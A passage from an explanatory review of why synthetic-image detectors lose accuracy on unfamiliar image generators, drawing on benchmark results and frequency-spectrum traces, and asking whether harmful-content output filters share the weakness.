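# Why synthetic-image detectors fail on new generators, and whether harmful-content filters on generated images fail for the same reasons

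## What do synthetic-image detectors and harmful-content filters do?

An image generator is a model that produces images, usually from a written prompt. A synthetic-image detector, or detector, estimates whether an image came from a generator or a camera. A harmful-content classifier estimates whether an image shows something that a policy prohibits, such as gore or sexual acts, whatever the image's source. Developers can use a harmful-content classifier as an output filter, to block a generator's prohibited images before the user sees them. Detectors are known to fail often on images from generators that were absent from their training data. It is less clear whether output filters share this weakness. The question matters because several widely used filters were trained only on photographs.

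If someone generates a convincing picture of a bloody street stabbing, a detector should label it "generated" and a filter should label it "harmful". Neither label implies the other, because a press photograph of a real stabbing may be just as harmful, and a generated picture of a kitten is harmless. The two classifiers therefore need different information from the same pixels. A generator's architecture or processing can leave a faint statistical pattern in its images, called a generator trace, which is valuable evidence for a detector but does not help a filter recognize blood.

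The correct answer for a detector depends on how the picture was made, while the correct answer for a filter depends on a policy, and policies vary. The violence policy for ShieldGemma 2, which classifies harmful content in both photographs and generated images, covers "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence" (Google, *ShieldGemma model card*). *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such classifiers, uses an older OpenAI policy that covers violent acts and the suffering or humiliation of others, which would presumably include a bloodless beating as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a policy of generally allowing violence in artistic or fictional contexts but trying to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts. Under that policy, the stabbing might be allowed as an oil painting but blocked as a fake photograph.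 People also disagree about which images are harmful. The annotators who labelled the *UnsafeBench* images safe or unsafe reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any error rate for a filter partly reflects such disagreement.

Some products that companies offer as AI detectors work differently, by looking for a watermark. Google's SynthID embeds an invisible watermark in an image when a participating generator creates it, and a watermark reader later checks for it. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) points out that the public checking tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each cover only content from particular companies' own generators. A watermark reader has nothing to find in images from other generators, so its ability to generalise is hardly at issue. Failures need explaining in detectors that are supposed to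 work whatever the generator, such as Nvidia's detector for synthetic video, which looks for statistical and frequency-domain traces.

### Three families of generator

The oldest family of generators in the experiments is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its developer trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into an image, and the other tries to tell those images from real ones. Each network learns from the other's mistakes. After training, the first network alone produces an image in a single pass. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) names StyleGAN and BigGAN as high-quality examples, though such models often worked only in narrow domains or needed special techniques to keep training stable. GANs were also prone to mode collapse, in which the network produces only a few kinds of image.

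A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. It learns to do this by training on images to which the developer has added noise. A text encoder, often CLIP (a model that places images and captions in one shared numerical space), lets the prompt guide each step. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed representation of the image, its "latent", and then converts the result to pixels, which takes much less computation. DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen are also diffusion models. Diffusion models came to dominate text-to-image generation, and *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers optimised most safety filters and fake-image detectors for them.

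The newest family consists of multimodal language models that produce images as well as text. In the simplest design, called autoregressive, a tokenizer converts images into sequences of codes, and a single transformer predicts the codes one at a time, much as it predicts words. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) lists Chameleon and Janus as autoregressive and also describes two hybrids. In BAGEL, one transformer processes both text and images while diffusion predicts the image. In Qwen-Image, a language model converts the prompt into an internal representation, which a separate diffusion model uses to generate the image. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) sorts these systems into diffusion-based, autoregressive and hybrid.

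The boundary between the second and third families is therefore blurred. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E. But a sample image in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard on which a transformer feeds a diffusion stage that outputs the pixels. This is only a hint about the design. Leng and colleagues count Bagel as a multimodal language model and compare it with diffusion models, although it also generates images by diffusion. The family name is a better guide to how a system interprets a prompt than to how it makes pixels, and detectors that rely on generator traces depend on how the pixels were made.

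### Where an output filter sits

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a sequence of checks. A language model first examines the request and refuses it if it violates policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and any uploaded images, and can block generation. If the request passes, the generator makes the picture. The safety reasoning model then checks the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes. This last check is the output filter, and it is the only one of them that examines what the generator made, so in the stabbing example it matters when the prompt looked innocent or the earlier checks missed something.

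Stable Diffusion comes with a simpler filter, which encodes each finished image with CLIP and measures its distance from 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex". The filter blocks any image that is too close to one of them, as judged by preset thresholds. Those concepts are sexual, so the filter does not cover our stabbing example. As Giakoumoglou and colleagues note, anyone who downloads an open model can also switch off the external filter. Output filters therefore mainly protect services that the developer runs. Developers without their own filter can use a ready-made one such as ShieldGemma 2, which Google recommends for screening both the images that users feed to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) and the images that a generator produces.

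A social platform, by contrast, receives photographs, screenshots and generated pictures mixed together, often without knowing which is which. Pinterest reads an image's metadata and also runs classifiers meant to recognise generated content without an obvious marker. Meta warns its users that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it. Images from new generators arrive without notice and may have been cropped or recompressed.

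The developer of a generator knows which model made each image its filter examines, so it needs no detector to tell whether the image is synthetic. It also has the prompt and can generate as many sample images as it is willing to label. Because it chooses when to release a new generator, it has time to test the filter first. It could therefore close the gap between the filter's training data and the images the filter will examine, but only if it trains or adjusts the filter. A developer that installs a public classifier unchanged also takes on its training data, and according to Qu and colleagues, both platforms and developers rely on such classifiers.

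### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

Most of these classifiers compute a score and leave the verdict to a cut-off. ShieldGemma 2 shows how a language model can supply one. It receives an image, a written policy and the question whether the image violates the policy. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, then compute:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

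Here LL is the log likelihood that the model gives to the word "Yes" or "No", T is a temperature that makes the scores more or less extreme, and α is a constant that pulls them toward 0.5. The classifier flags any image that scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful images but also blocks more innocent ones. The acceptable level of risk differs between applications, so the team argues that users should be able to set the threshold themselves.

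A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it classifies in use. An invented example can show how this affects the usual measures. A filter trained on photographs, with a threshold of 0.5, scores ten new photographs. The five harmful ones score 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, and the five harmless ones score 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

The filter flags five photographs, and four of them are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful images that the filter flags, which is four out of five, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, also 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is again 0.80. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's machine-learning course defines it as the probability that a classifier ranks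 a random positive example above a random negative one. Five harmful and five harmless photographs make 25 pairs, and the harmful photograph scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.45 and the harmless one 0.55. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, while random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

Suppose the same filter scores generated pictures of the same ten scenes, and the shift lowers every score by 0.30. The harmful pictures now score 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, and the harmless ones score 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. Only one picture still exceeds the threshold.

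| Measure | Photographs, threshold 0.5 | Generated pictures, threshold 0.5 | Generated pictures, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy (share of all ten judged correctly) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At the old threshold, the filter misses four out of five harmful pictures, but its AUC is unchanged because every score fell by the same amount and the order stayed the same. As Google explains, AUC measures how well a model ranks its inputs and ignores the absolute values. The developer can fix the filter by lowering the threshold to 0.2. If the shift had scrambled the order of the scores, AUC would have dropped toward 0.5 and no threshold would have fixed the filter. An experiment that reports only recall at one threshold doesn't show which of these problems occurred,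 and the second takes much more work to fix.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful images are. If the earlier example had 50 harmless photographs with the same spread of scores as before, and still five harmful ones, the filter would wrongly flag ten photographs instead of one. Recall would still be 0.80 and AUC 0.96, but precision would fall to 0.29 and F1 to 0.42, even though the filter is the same. F1 figures from test sets with different proportions of harmful images are therefore not directly comparable.

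### The argument from detectors to filters

The reasoning that leads from failing detectors to doubts about filters runs as follows.

1. Detectors often fail when images come from a source that supplied none of their training data.
2. A harmful-content filter that learned from photographs also faces a new source whenever it screens generated pictures.
3. A change of source that breaks a detector can break a harmful-content filter for the same reasons.
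4. Therefore harmful-content filters may fail on generated pictures.

Researchers have tested the first premise thoroughly. The standard method is the cross-generator test, which runs a classifier on images from a generator that was not used in its training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues observe that current detector benchmarks concentrate on differences between generator architectures, which are what this premise concerns, and pay much less attention to differences in what the images show.

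Some harmful-content filters were trained only on real-world images, but others were not. Qu and colleagues examined five conventional classifiers, three of which learned only from real-world images: Q16, which judges whether an image is morally negative, and NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which detect sexual content. A fourth, MultiHeaded, learned from 800 generated images, and they list no training data for the fifth, the Stable Diffusion filter. The ShieldGemma Team trained ShieldGemma 2 on both kinds of image, with 120,000 from the web and around 10,000 per policy from Imagen. Images from a GAN or a multimodal language model might still be unlike those it was trained on.

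A change of "source" can therefore mean two things. A cross-generator test usually takes a detector trained on photographs and one generator's images, and tests it on images from another generator. Q16 and NudeNet were trained on photographs and are applied to generated pictures of any kind, which is arguably a larger change. Evidence about one kind of change does not necessarily apply to the other, even for the same classifier.

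The argument depends most on the third premise, which researchers have tested least. An obvious reason to doubt it is that a detector has to identify an image's source, while a filter has to recognize content such as blood, which looks much the same in a photograph and in a good imitation of one. When Qu and colleagues began their benchmark, they considered it unclear whether existing safety classifiers would perform as well on AI-generated images. Running the same filter on comparable photographs and generated images can establish the conclusion directly, without evidence from detectors. It would not establish the third premise, since a filter might fail on generated images for reasons unrelated to why detectors fail, such as an unfamiliar artistic style.

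## How much accuracy do detectors lose when the generator changes?

### An early success with GANs

By 2019, several research groups had found that a detector trained on one GAN did poorly on images from another. In 2020, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported better results on unfamiliar generators in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half made by one GAN, ProGAN. They then tested it on images from ten other generators, including other GANs, a face-swapping tool and a program that sharpens low-resolution pictures. All of these generators used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers and combining neighbouring values.

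The detector transferred well to most of the new generators. Wang and colleagues measured average precision, which averages a detector's precision across levels of recall. Like AUC, it depends only on how the detector ranks the images, and here chance is 50%. One version of the detector scored 99.6% on StyleGAN, 98.2% on StarGAN, 89.0% on face swaps, 84.5% on BigGAN and 70.5% on the sharpened pictures. During training, Wang and colleagues had randomly blurred and compressed some of the images, which usually helped even on clean test images. Doing this at a higher rate, with a probability of one half for each, raised the score on GauGAN to 98.1%, from 67.0% with neither, but cut the score on face swaps from 98.2% to 66.3%.

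A 2021 replication under the same title improved on the original results. StyleGAN2 provided a more natural test, because its developers released it only as Wang and colleagues were finishing their work. Their detector scored 99.1% on it without retraining, according to the 2019 preprint. They concluded that training on the generators of the time could work for future ones, "given that they use similar underlying building blocks".

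Even within the GAN family, this detector could have high average precision but low accuracy, mainly because the threshold for labelling an image fake was misplaced. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints other researchers' results for a version of the detector. Its average precision was 91.4% on StyleGAN and 92.2% on GauGAN, but its accuracy was only 63.8% and 63.9%.

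The same detector failed more severely on images from diffusion models. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that includes it under its usual name, CNNSpot, reports about 52% accuracy and about 65% average precision on images from a latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion. With average precision that low, moving the threshold would have recovered little accuracy. Several newer detectors exceeded 95% accuracy on the same images, so the images contained usable evidence that CNNSpot had not learned to use.

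### Eight generators, eight detectors

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made these comparisons systematically in *GenImage*, a benchmark of about 1.35 million generated images and 1.33 million photographs. The generated images come from seven diffusion models and one GAN, BigGAN. The photographs come from ImageNet, which is sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, and the generated images show the same 1,000 kinds. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 detector for each generator, then tested every detector on every generator. About half of each test set was photographs, so a detector that calls everything real scores about 50%.

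The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for six of the eight generators. Each row is one detector.

| Trained on | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wukong | ADM | GLIDE | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 98.8 | 76.4 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| Wukong | 54.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 51.4 | 58.3 | 50.9 |
| ADM | 58.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 88.3 |
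| GLIDE | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| BigGAN | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 68.4 | 99.9 |

Every detector is nearly perfect on the generator it was trained on, and most are close to chance on the others. In the full matrix, accuracy averages about 62% across the 56 combinations where the training and test generators differ. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong have similar architectures, and their detectors are at least 98% accurate on one another's images. Without those six combinations, the average falls to about 58%.

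Whether two generators belong to the same family is a poor predictor of how well a detector trained on one will work on the other. A detector trained on images from ADM, a diffusion model, reached 88.3% accuracy on BigGAN, which is a GAN, but only 53.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, another diffusion model. Transfer can also work in only one direction. The ADM detector recognised GLIDE's images almost perfectly, while the GLIDE detector scored 56.0% on ADM's.

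Accuracy alone does not distinguish missed generated images from wrongly flagged photographs, but the Stable Diffusion 1.4 detector's errors on Midjourney were probably mostly missed images. The detector scored 99.9% on its own test set, so it must have passed almost all the ImageNet photographs there. The photographs in the Midjourney test set also come from ImageNet. If the detector passed almost all of those too, its 54.9% accuracy means it caught only about one in ten of the Midjourney images.

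A larger training set improved accuracy much more on the generator the detector was trained on than on others. When Zhu and colleagues increased the training images from 1,600 to 162,000, accuracy on that generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, rose from 73.6% to 99.9%. Average accuracy over all eight generators, which include Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two closely related models, rose only from 60.9% to 72.1%.

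The matrix gives accuracy at a single threshold, so it does not show how much a better threshold would recover. Park and colleagues trained several detectors on GenImage's ADM images and reported both accuracy and average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector called DRCT had an accuracy of 68.9% but an average precision of 96.4%, and CNNSpot had 57.8% and 86.2%. For these two, a large part of the loss came from a misplaced threshold. PatchFor had 50.0% and 69.2%, so it had also lost most of its ability to rank the images. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examines a bias in GenImage caused by differences in file format, which may also affect these scores.

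### Misses and false alarms

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, keeping the content of the images the same. They trained five detectors to distinguish human paintings from pictures by two older generators, a latent diffusion model and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each detector was an unchanged pretrained image model with a single trained layer on top. They set each detector's threshold using further images from the older generators, then kept that threshold fixed.

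The test on the new generator used 10,000 human paintings that the detectors had not seen, 1,000 in each of ten styles. A captioning program described each painting, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made a picture from each description. The generated pictures therefore had roughly the same subjects and styles as the human paintings.

| Detector | Recall, old generators | Recall, new generator | Missed out of 10,000 | Human paintings wrongly flagged | AUC, old generators | AUC, new generator |
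|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 4,324 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 4,444 | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 5,255 | 4.3% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 5,381 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 5,807 | 8.2% | 0.98 | 0.80 |

False alarms on human paintings hardly changed from the earlier test. Almost all the added errors were missed generated pictures, so a platform that tracked only complaints from wrongly accused artists would not have noticed the decline. The best detector, CLIP, missed 43% of the new pictures, but its AUC was still 0.97. Since it flagged only 0.2% of human paintings, its users could lower the threshold considerably before false alarms became a problem. The AUC of the worst detector, ResNet-18, fell to 0.80, and no threshold would restore its earlier performance.

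The loss also varied with the style of the pictures. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the new pictures in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints, but only 34% of those in the Realist style. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one new generator, and that its prompts came from a different process than those for the older pictures. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the prompts.

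Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, compared two current commercial generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, on scientific figures. Both generators made new versions of figures from published papers, so the subject matter was again similar. The researchers also converted every image to the same file format and matched its resolution to the original figure, so that detectors couldn't use either difference as a clue.

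Effort, a detector designed to generalise, caught 97.57% of other Nano Banana figures after training on Nano Banana figures, but only 28.40% of GPT figures. It correctly passed 99.72% of real figures, so nearly all its errors were misses. When trained on GPT figures instead, it caught 98.99% of GPT figures and 51.95% of Nano Banana figures. Across all nine detectors in the study, training on Nano Banana figures gave an average recall of 83.3% on Nano Banana and 48.7% on GPT. Training on GPT figures gave 87.5% on GPT and 26.1% on Nano Banana.

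NPR, also trained on Nano Banana figures, still caught 87.69% of the GPT figures, but it wrongly flagged about a third of real ones. High recall on a new generator alone therefore doesn't show that a detector has transferred, since a detector that flags everything would have perfect recall.

Hu and colleagues also ran the nine detectors without training them on any scientific figures. The detectors caught between 0.2% and 15.3% of the generated figures and passed between 88.7% and 100% of the real ones. These are the lowest recall rates in the study, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of changing generators because the subject matter changed too, from photographs of scenes and objects to diagrams and charts.

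### Current generators and commercial detectors

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators, including ones that people now use. The released detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 72.1% accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. RINE's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 50.4% between the same two generators, while DE-FAKE's fell only from 80.5% to 75.3%. In *AIGI-26* (2026), another benchmark of modern generators, recent detectors are mostly between 50% and 75% accurate.

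Newer generators are not always harder to detect. B-Free scored 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5, lower than on that model's successor. Detectors also don't always fail on generators missing from their training data. In the same comparison, a version of B-Free retrained without images from any of the 33 generators scored 95.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 76.4% on GPT-Image-2.

Leng and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Winston.AI and Illuminarty, and two open ones, DE-FAKE and AIorNot-SigLIP2. They gave each of 2,000 harmless captions from two photograph collections to seven generators. Two were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the other five were multimodal language models (Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U). Each detector's score is its recall, the share of generated images it flagged, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

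All four detectors generally caught fewer images from the multimodal models than from the diffusion models. The gap was widest for AIorNot-SigLIP2. Among images generated from one collection of captions, it caught more than 81% of those from each diffusion model, but 60.0% of VILA-U's and 47.8% of Janus's. DE-FAKE's recall was only slightly lower on the multimodal models and remained high. The commercial services also tended to catch fewer images from the multimodal models. However, this test used only open generators, and a service may have had more reason to prepare for the most popular commercial ones.

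### Training on one generator or on several

Leng and colleagues then tested whether the multimodal models' images were inherently hard to detect or just unfamiliar to the detector. They retrained DE-FAKE on data whose generated half came equally from all seven generators. Fine-tuning the existing detector on 2,800 images improved its accuracy on the multimodal models by up to 20%. Training it from scratch on 42,000 images raised accuracy above 90% for every generator, so unfamiliarity explains most of the original gap.

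In the single-source version, where Janus supplied all the generated images, DE-FAKE became almost perfect on Janus but did poorly on the other generators, including the other multimodal models. Fine-tuning did less harm than training from scratch, apparently because the detector kept some of what it had learned before. The label "multimodal language model" therefore predicts transfer no better than "diffusion model" did in GenImage.

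The multi-source result comes from a test on the same seven generators used for training. It shows that a detector can learn several generators at once, which is useful to a platform that can collect samples from each of them, but not that it can recognise an eighth. Training on several generators can still fail on one of them. When Hu and colleagues trained detectors on both Nano Banana and GPT figures, Effort caught 92.63% of the Nano Banana figures and 95.81% of the GPT figures, while PatchFor caught 95.14% of the GPT figures but only 11.58% of the Nano Banana ones.

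*REALIS* (2026) provides the best evidence that new generators do not always defeat detectors. It tests detectors on generators that were absent from a broad training set. Detectors fine-tuned on its images had a mean AUC of 0.865 on generators from the training data and 0.853 on held-out ones in the same test set. In the validation set, mean AUC was slightly higher on the held-out generators, at 0.870 against 0.864. But on a separate group of generators that the benchmark labels "Expert", mean AUC was only about 0.75 for both open and proprietary models. Recall at the default threshold of 0.5 was also low on several of these generators.

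How much accuracy a detector loses depends on which generators it was trained on and how closely the new one resembles them. Detectors trained on a single generator often drop to near-chance accuracy on new ones. Training on many generators almost eliminates the loss for some unseen generators, but the loss for others is still large. The first premise of the argument about filters therefore needs qualifying, because detectors often fail on a new generator, but its being new is not enough to make them fail.

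### More detailed prompts

Images from the same generator can change with the prompt. Leng and colleagues took 1,000 short captions and had GPT-4o expand them twice, using the original photographs to add scene details. They gave all three versions to the seven generators and tested the images with the multi-source DE-FAKE detector, which had been trained on images from all seven.

Longer prompts made the multimodal models' images harder to detect. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U, with most of the drop at the first expansion. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, it stayed near 99.7%. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to the multimodal models' better understanding of long prompts, which lets them produce more realistic scenes. This is plausible, but the detector had trained only on images from ordinary captions, so the detailed scenes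 may have been unfamiliar to it. Either way, a detector's accuracy on one set of prompts may not hold for different prompts, even with the same generator.

### Compression, resizing and images in circulation

Recompressing or resizing images can make a detector fail even when the generator stays the same. Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested them on compressed or shrunken images from the same generator. With JPEG compression at quality 65, ResNet-50's accuracy was 51.9%, about as low as on Midjourney images. Its accuracy was 96.2% on images reduced to 112 pixels, but only 57.4% on images reduced to 64 pixels.

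CNNSpot had the opposite weakness. Its training includes compressed and blurred images, and it scored 97.3% on the compressed images. That training did not protect it against resizing, and it scored 50.0% on the images reduced to 112 pixels.

Even very light compression can reduce accuracy. Effort reached 95.58% accuracy when Hu and colleagues trained it on clean figures from both of their generators, but JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, reduced this to 71.60%. CNNSpot lost less than two points under the same compression, though it had started at only 82.50%. Compression cannot explain Effort's earlier fall from 97.57% to 28.40%, because Hu and colleagues had put all the figures in one format before comparing generators.

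Tests on images from social media combine them. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 66,135 pairs of an image post on X and a Community Note, a short correction that users attach to a post and other users rate. Keyword rules and a vision-language model classed the images in 16.3% of the pairs as AI-generated. In a manual check of a sample, 91% of the labels for AI-generated images were right.

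Chrysidis and colleagues used images from these posts to test how well specialised detectors and vision-language models distinguish authentic pictures from AI-generated ones. Both became consistently worse over time. X presumably processed earlier and later images in similar ways, so the decline is stronger evidence of an effect from the generators than a single low score would be. But the subjects of the pictures and the habits of the people posting them may also have changed, so the test can't isolate that effect. Images entered the collection only if someone thought they were worth correcting, which may leave out the most convincing fakes. The collection also has 86,131 pairs of notes and video posts, but the detectors were tested only on still images, so the results provide no evidence about face-swapped or fully generated video.

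*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tests detectors, including the commercial service Hive, on 200 real images and 200 images from a very recent generator, GPT-Image-2, that people shared on X in April 2026. Two of the detectors flagged none of the real images, which fits the low false-alarm rates in the art and Effort results. Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which on a large platform could mean about 15,000 false accusations per million real images uploaded. A watermark reader could not have replaced the detectors, because OpenAI's check found a SynthID watermark in only 36 of the 200 generated images and in none of those posted before 25 April.

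## Why do detectors fail on new generators?

Researchers have isolated three causes of these failures. Different generators leave different statistical traces in their images, so a detector that has learned one generator's traces may miss another's images. Training can also teach a detector to treat every image as real unless it contains one particular trace. Finally, in many training datasets, photographs and generated images differ in accidental ways, such as file format, and a detector can learn those differences instead of the traces.

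### How upsampling leaves a trace

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) showed in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that upsampling, the steps in which a GAN enlarges its small grid of numbers, adds a regular pattern. The pattern is faint in the image but clear in its frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and the spectrum is the strength of each wave. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. In photographs, strength falls smoothly as frequency rises.

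The usual way to double a grid is to put a zero after every value and then apply a convolution, which fills the gaps by mixing neighbouring values. Zhang and colleagues worked out what the zeros do to a single row of N values, x(0) to x(N − 1). Its Fourier transform is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N),

where the sum runs over n from 0 to N − 1. After the insertion, the row has 2N values and x(n) sits at position 2n. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new transform is

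X′(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πik·2n/2N) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N).

For k below N, this is X(k). For k = N + k′, every term gains the factor e^(−2πin), which equals 1, so X′(N + k′) = X(k′). The longer row's spectrum is therefore two consecutive copies of the original spectrum. For example, the row (4, 2) has the spectrum (6, 2), and the row (4, 0, 2, 0) has (6, 2, 6, 2).

The second copy is false fine detail, and the convolution has to suppress it by blurring. In transposed convolution, the generator learns the convolution during training, and it may not blur enough. Nearest-neighbour upsampling repeats each value, which acts as a fixed blur and removes more of the copy, but not all of it. Stronger blurring would make the image visibly soft. In a face from a GAN that doubles its grid twice, Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at 1/4 and 3/4 of the spectrum's width and height, and a faint checkerboard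 in the face itself.

To test whether this pattern affects detectors, they changed only the upsampler in CycleGAN, which converts pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras. A detector trained on images from the transposed-convolution version was 93.1% accurate on that version but only 54.0% accurate on the nearest-neighbour version. A detector trained on the nearest-neighbour version was 89.4% accurate on the transposed-convolution version, perhaps because nearest-neighbour upsampling leaves a weaker pattern for a detector to rely on. A detector trained on both versions scored 93.4% and 96.5%. The pictures and the rest of the design stayed the same, so a change of upsampler alone can be enough to make a detector fail.

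Zhang and colleagues also showed that a detector can be trained on this pattern without any images from a real GAN. They passed photographs through a network with typical GAN upsampling, which returned near-identical copies, and trained a detector to distinguish the copies' spectra from the originals'. The detector was 98.7% accurate on StarGAN, whose upsamplers resemble those in the network, but only 50.0% accurate on GauGAN, which uses five nearest-neighbour upsamplers.

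### The traces of diffusion models

Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, compared the spectra of images from five GANs and five diffusion models. All ten models were trained on the same bedroom photographs, so subject matter could not explain any differences. The spectra from every GAN showed a regular grid of bright spots. Those from four of the diffusion models, which remove noise directly from the pixels, showed almost no grid. The fifth, a latent diffusion model, produced a weaker grid than the GANs did. Ricker and colleagues suggest that this grid comes from the autoencoder, the network that converts the model's compressed representation of the image into pixels.

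The spacing of the spots supports this. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) examined three latent diffusion models. In two of them, the autoencoder enlarges the latent by a factor of four, and the spots fall at multiples of 1/4 of the sampling frequency. In the third, the factor is eight and the spots fall at multiples of 1/8. These positions match those calculated above for the repeated copies. Training the first two models on different photographs made only a minor difference to their spots.

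In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) isolated the autoencoder's contribution. They ran photographs through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder without any denoising, then trained a detector to tell the photographs from the reconstructions. Each photograph and its reconstruction had the same subject and dimensions, so the detector had little to learn from except the autoencoder's traces. It still detected images that latent diffusion models had generated in full. A reproduction study, *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), confirmed that the method works and found that reconstructions and fully generated images have similar frequency characteristics.

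Images from diffusion models also differ from photographs in the shape of their spectrum. Ricker and colleagues found that images from all five diffusion models they tested had too little strength at the highest frequencies, whereas those from four of the five GANs had too much. They attribute the shortfall to the training objective. A diffusion model settles the layout of an image in its early denoising steps and the finest detail in the last few, which are the hardest to learn. The usual objective, chosen because it produces better-looking pictures, gives those last steps less weight than a more exact one would. When they followed one model through its 1,000 steps, the spectrum came closest to that of photographs about ten steps before the end, then the images lost too much fine detail. Using more denoising steps reduced the shortfall.

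A detector that had learned to treat excess fine detail as a sign of generation might therefore rate a diffusion image as even more photographic than a photograph. Other traces may have no such relation to each other and simply occupy different frequencies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, describe ProGAN's trace as vertical stripes in the spectrum and Stable Diffusion 1.4's as isolated spots. They model a generated image's spectrum as that of a photograph plus a deviation Δ specific to the generator. If two generators A and B deviate at separate frequencies, then

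|Δ_A − Δ_B| = |Δ_A| + |Δ_B|.

Across eight pairs of generators, the correlation between the two sides of the equation averaged 0.874 and ranged from 0.783 to 0.989. This fits the idea that the generators leave separate traces but does not prove it, because the equation also holds if they deviate in opposite directions at the same frequency, as GANs and diffusion models tend to do at the highest frequencies. In either case, a detector tuned to one generator's deviation would probably not flag the other's.

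Some apparent traces of a generator come from its training data. Corvi and colleagues found a regular pattern in images from two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs. It matched the pattern left by JPEG compression at quality 75, which is how the training photographs had been compressed. The same two models did not produce the pattern when trained on ImageNet, where JPEG traces are barely visible. Generators with identical architectures can therefore leave different traces, which makes it even harder to predict from a generator's design whether a detector will work on it.

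### Do detectors depend on the peaks?

Detectors do not necessarily use every trace in a generated image. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors rely on spectral peaks by removing them from uncompressed images made by eight generators, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They deleted the frequencies at multiples of 1/8 or 1/16, along with a small area around each, and counted how many images the detectors still flagged.

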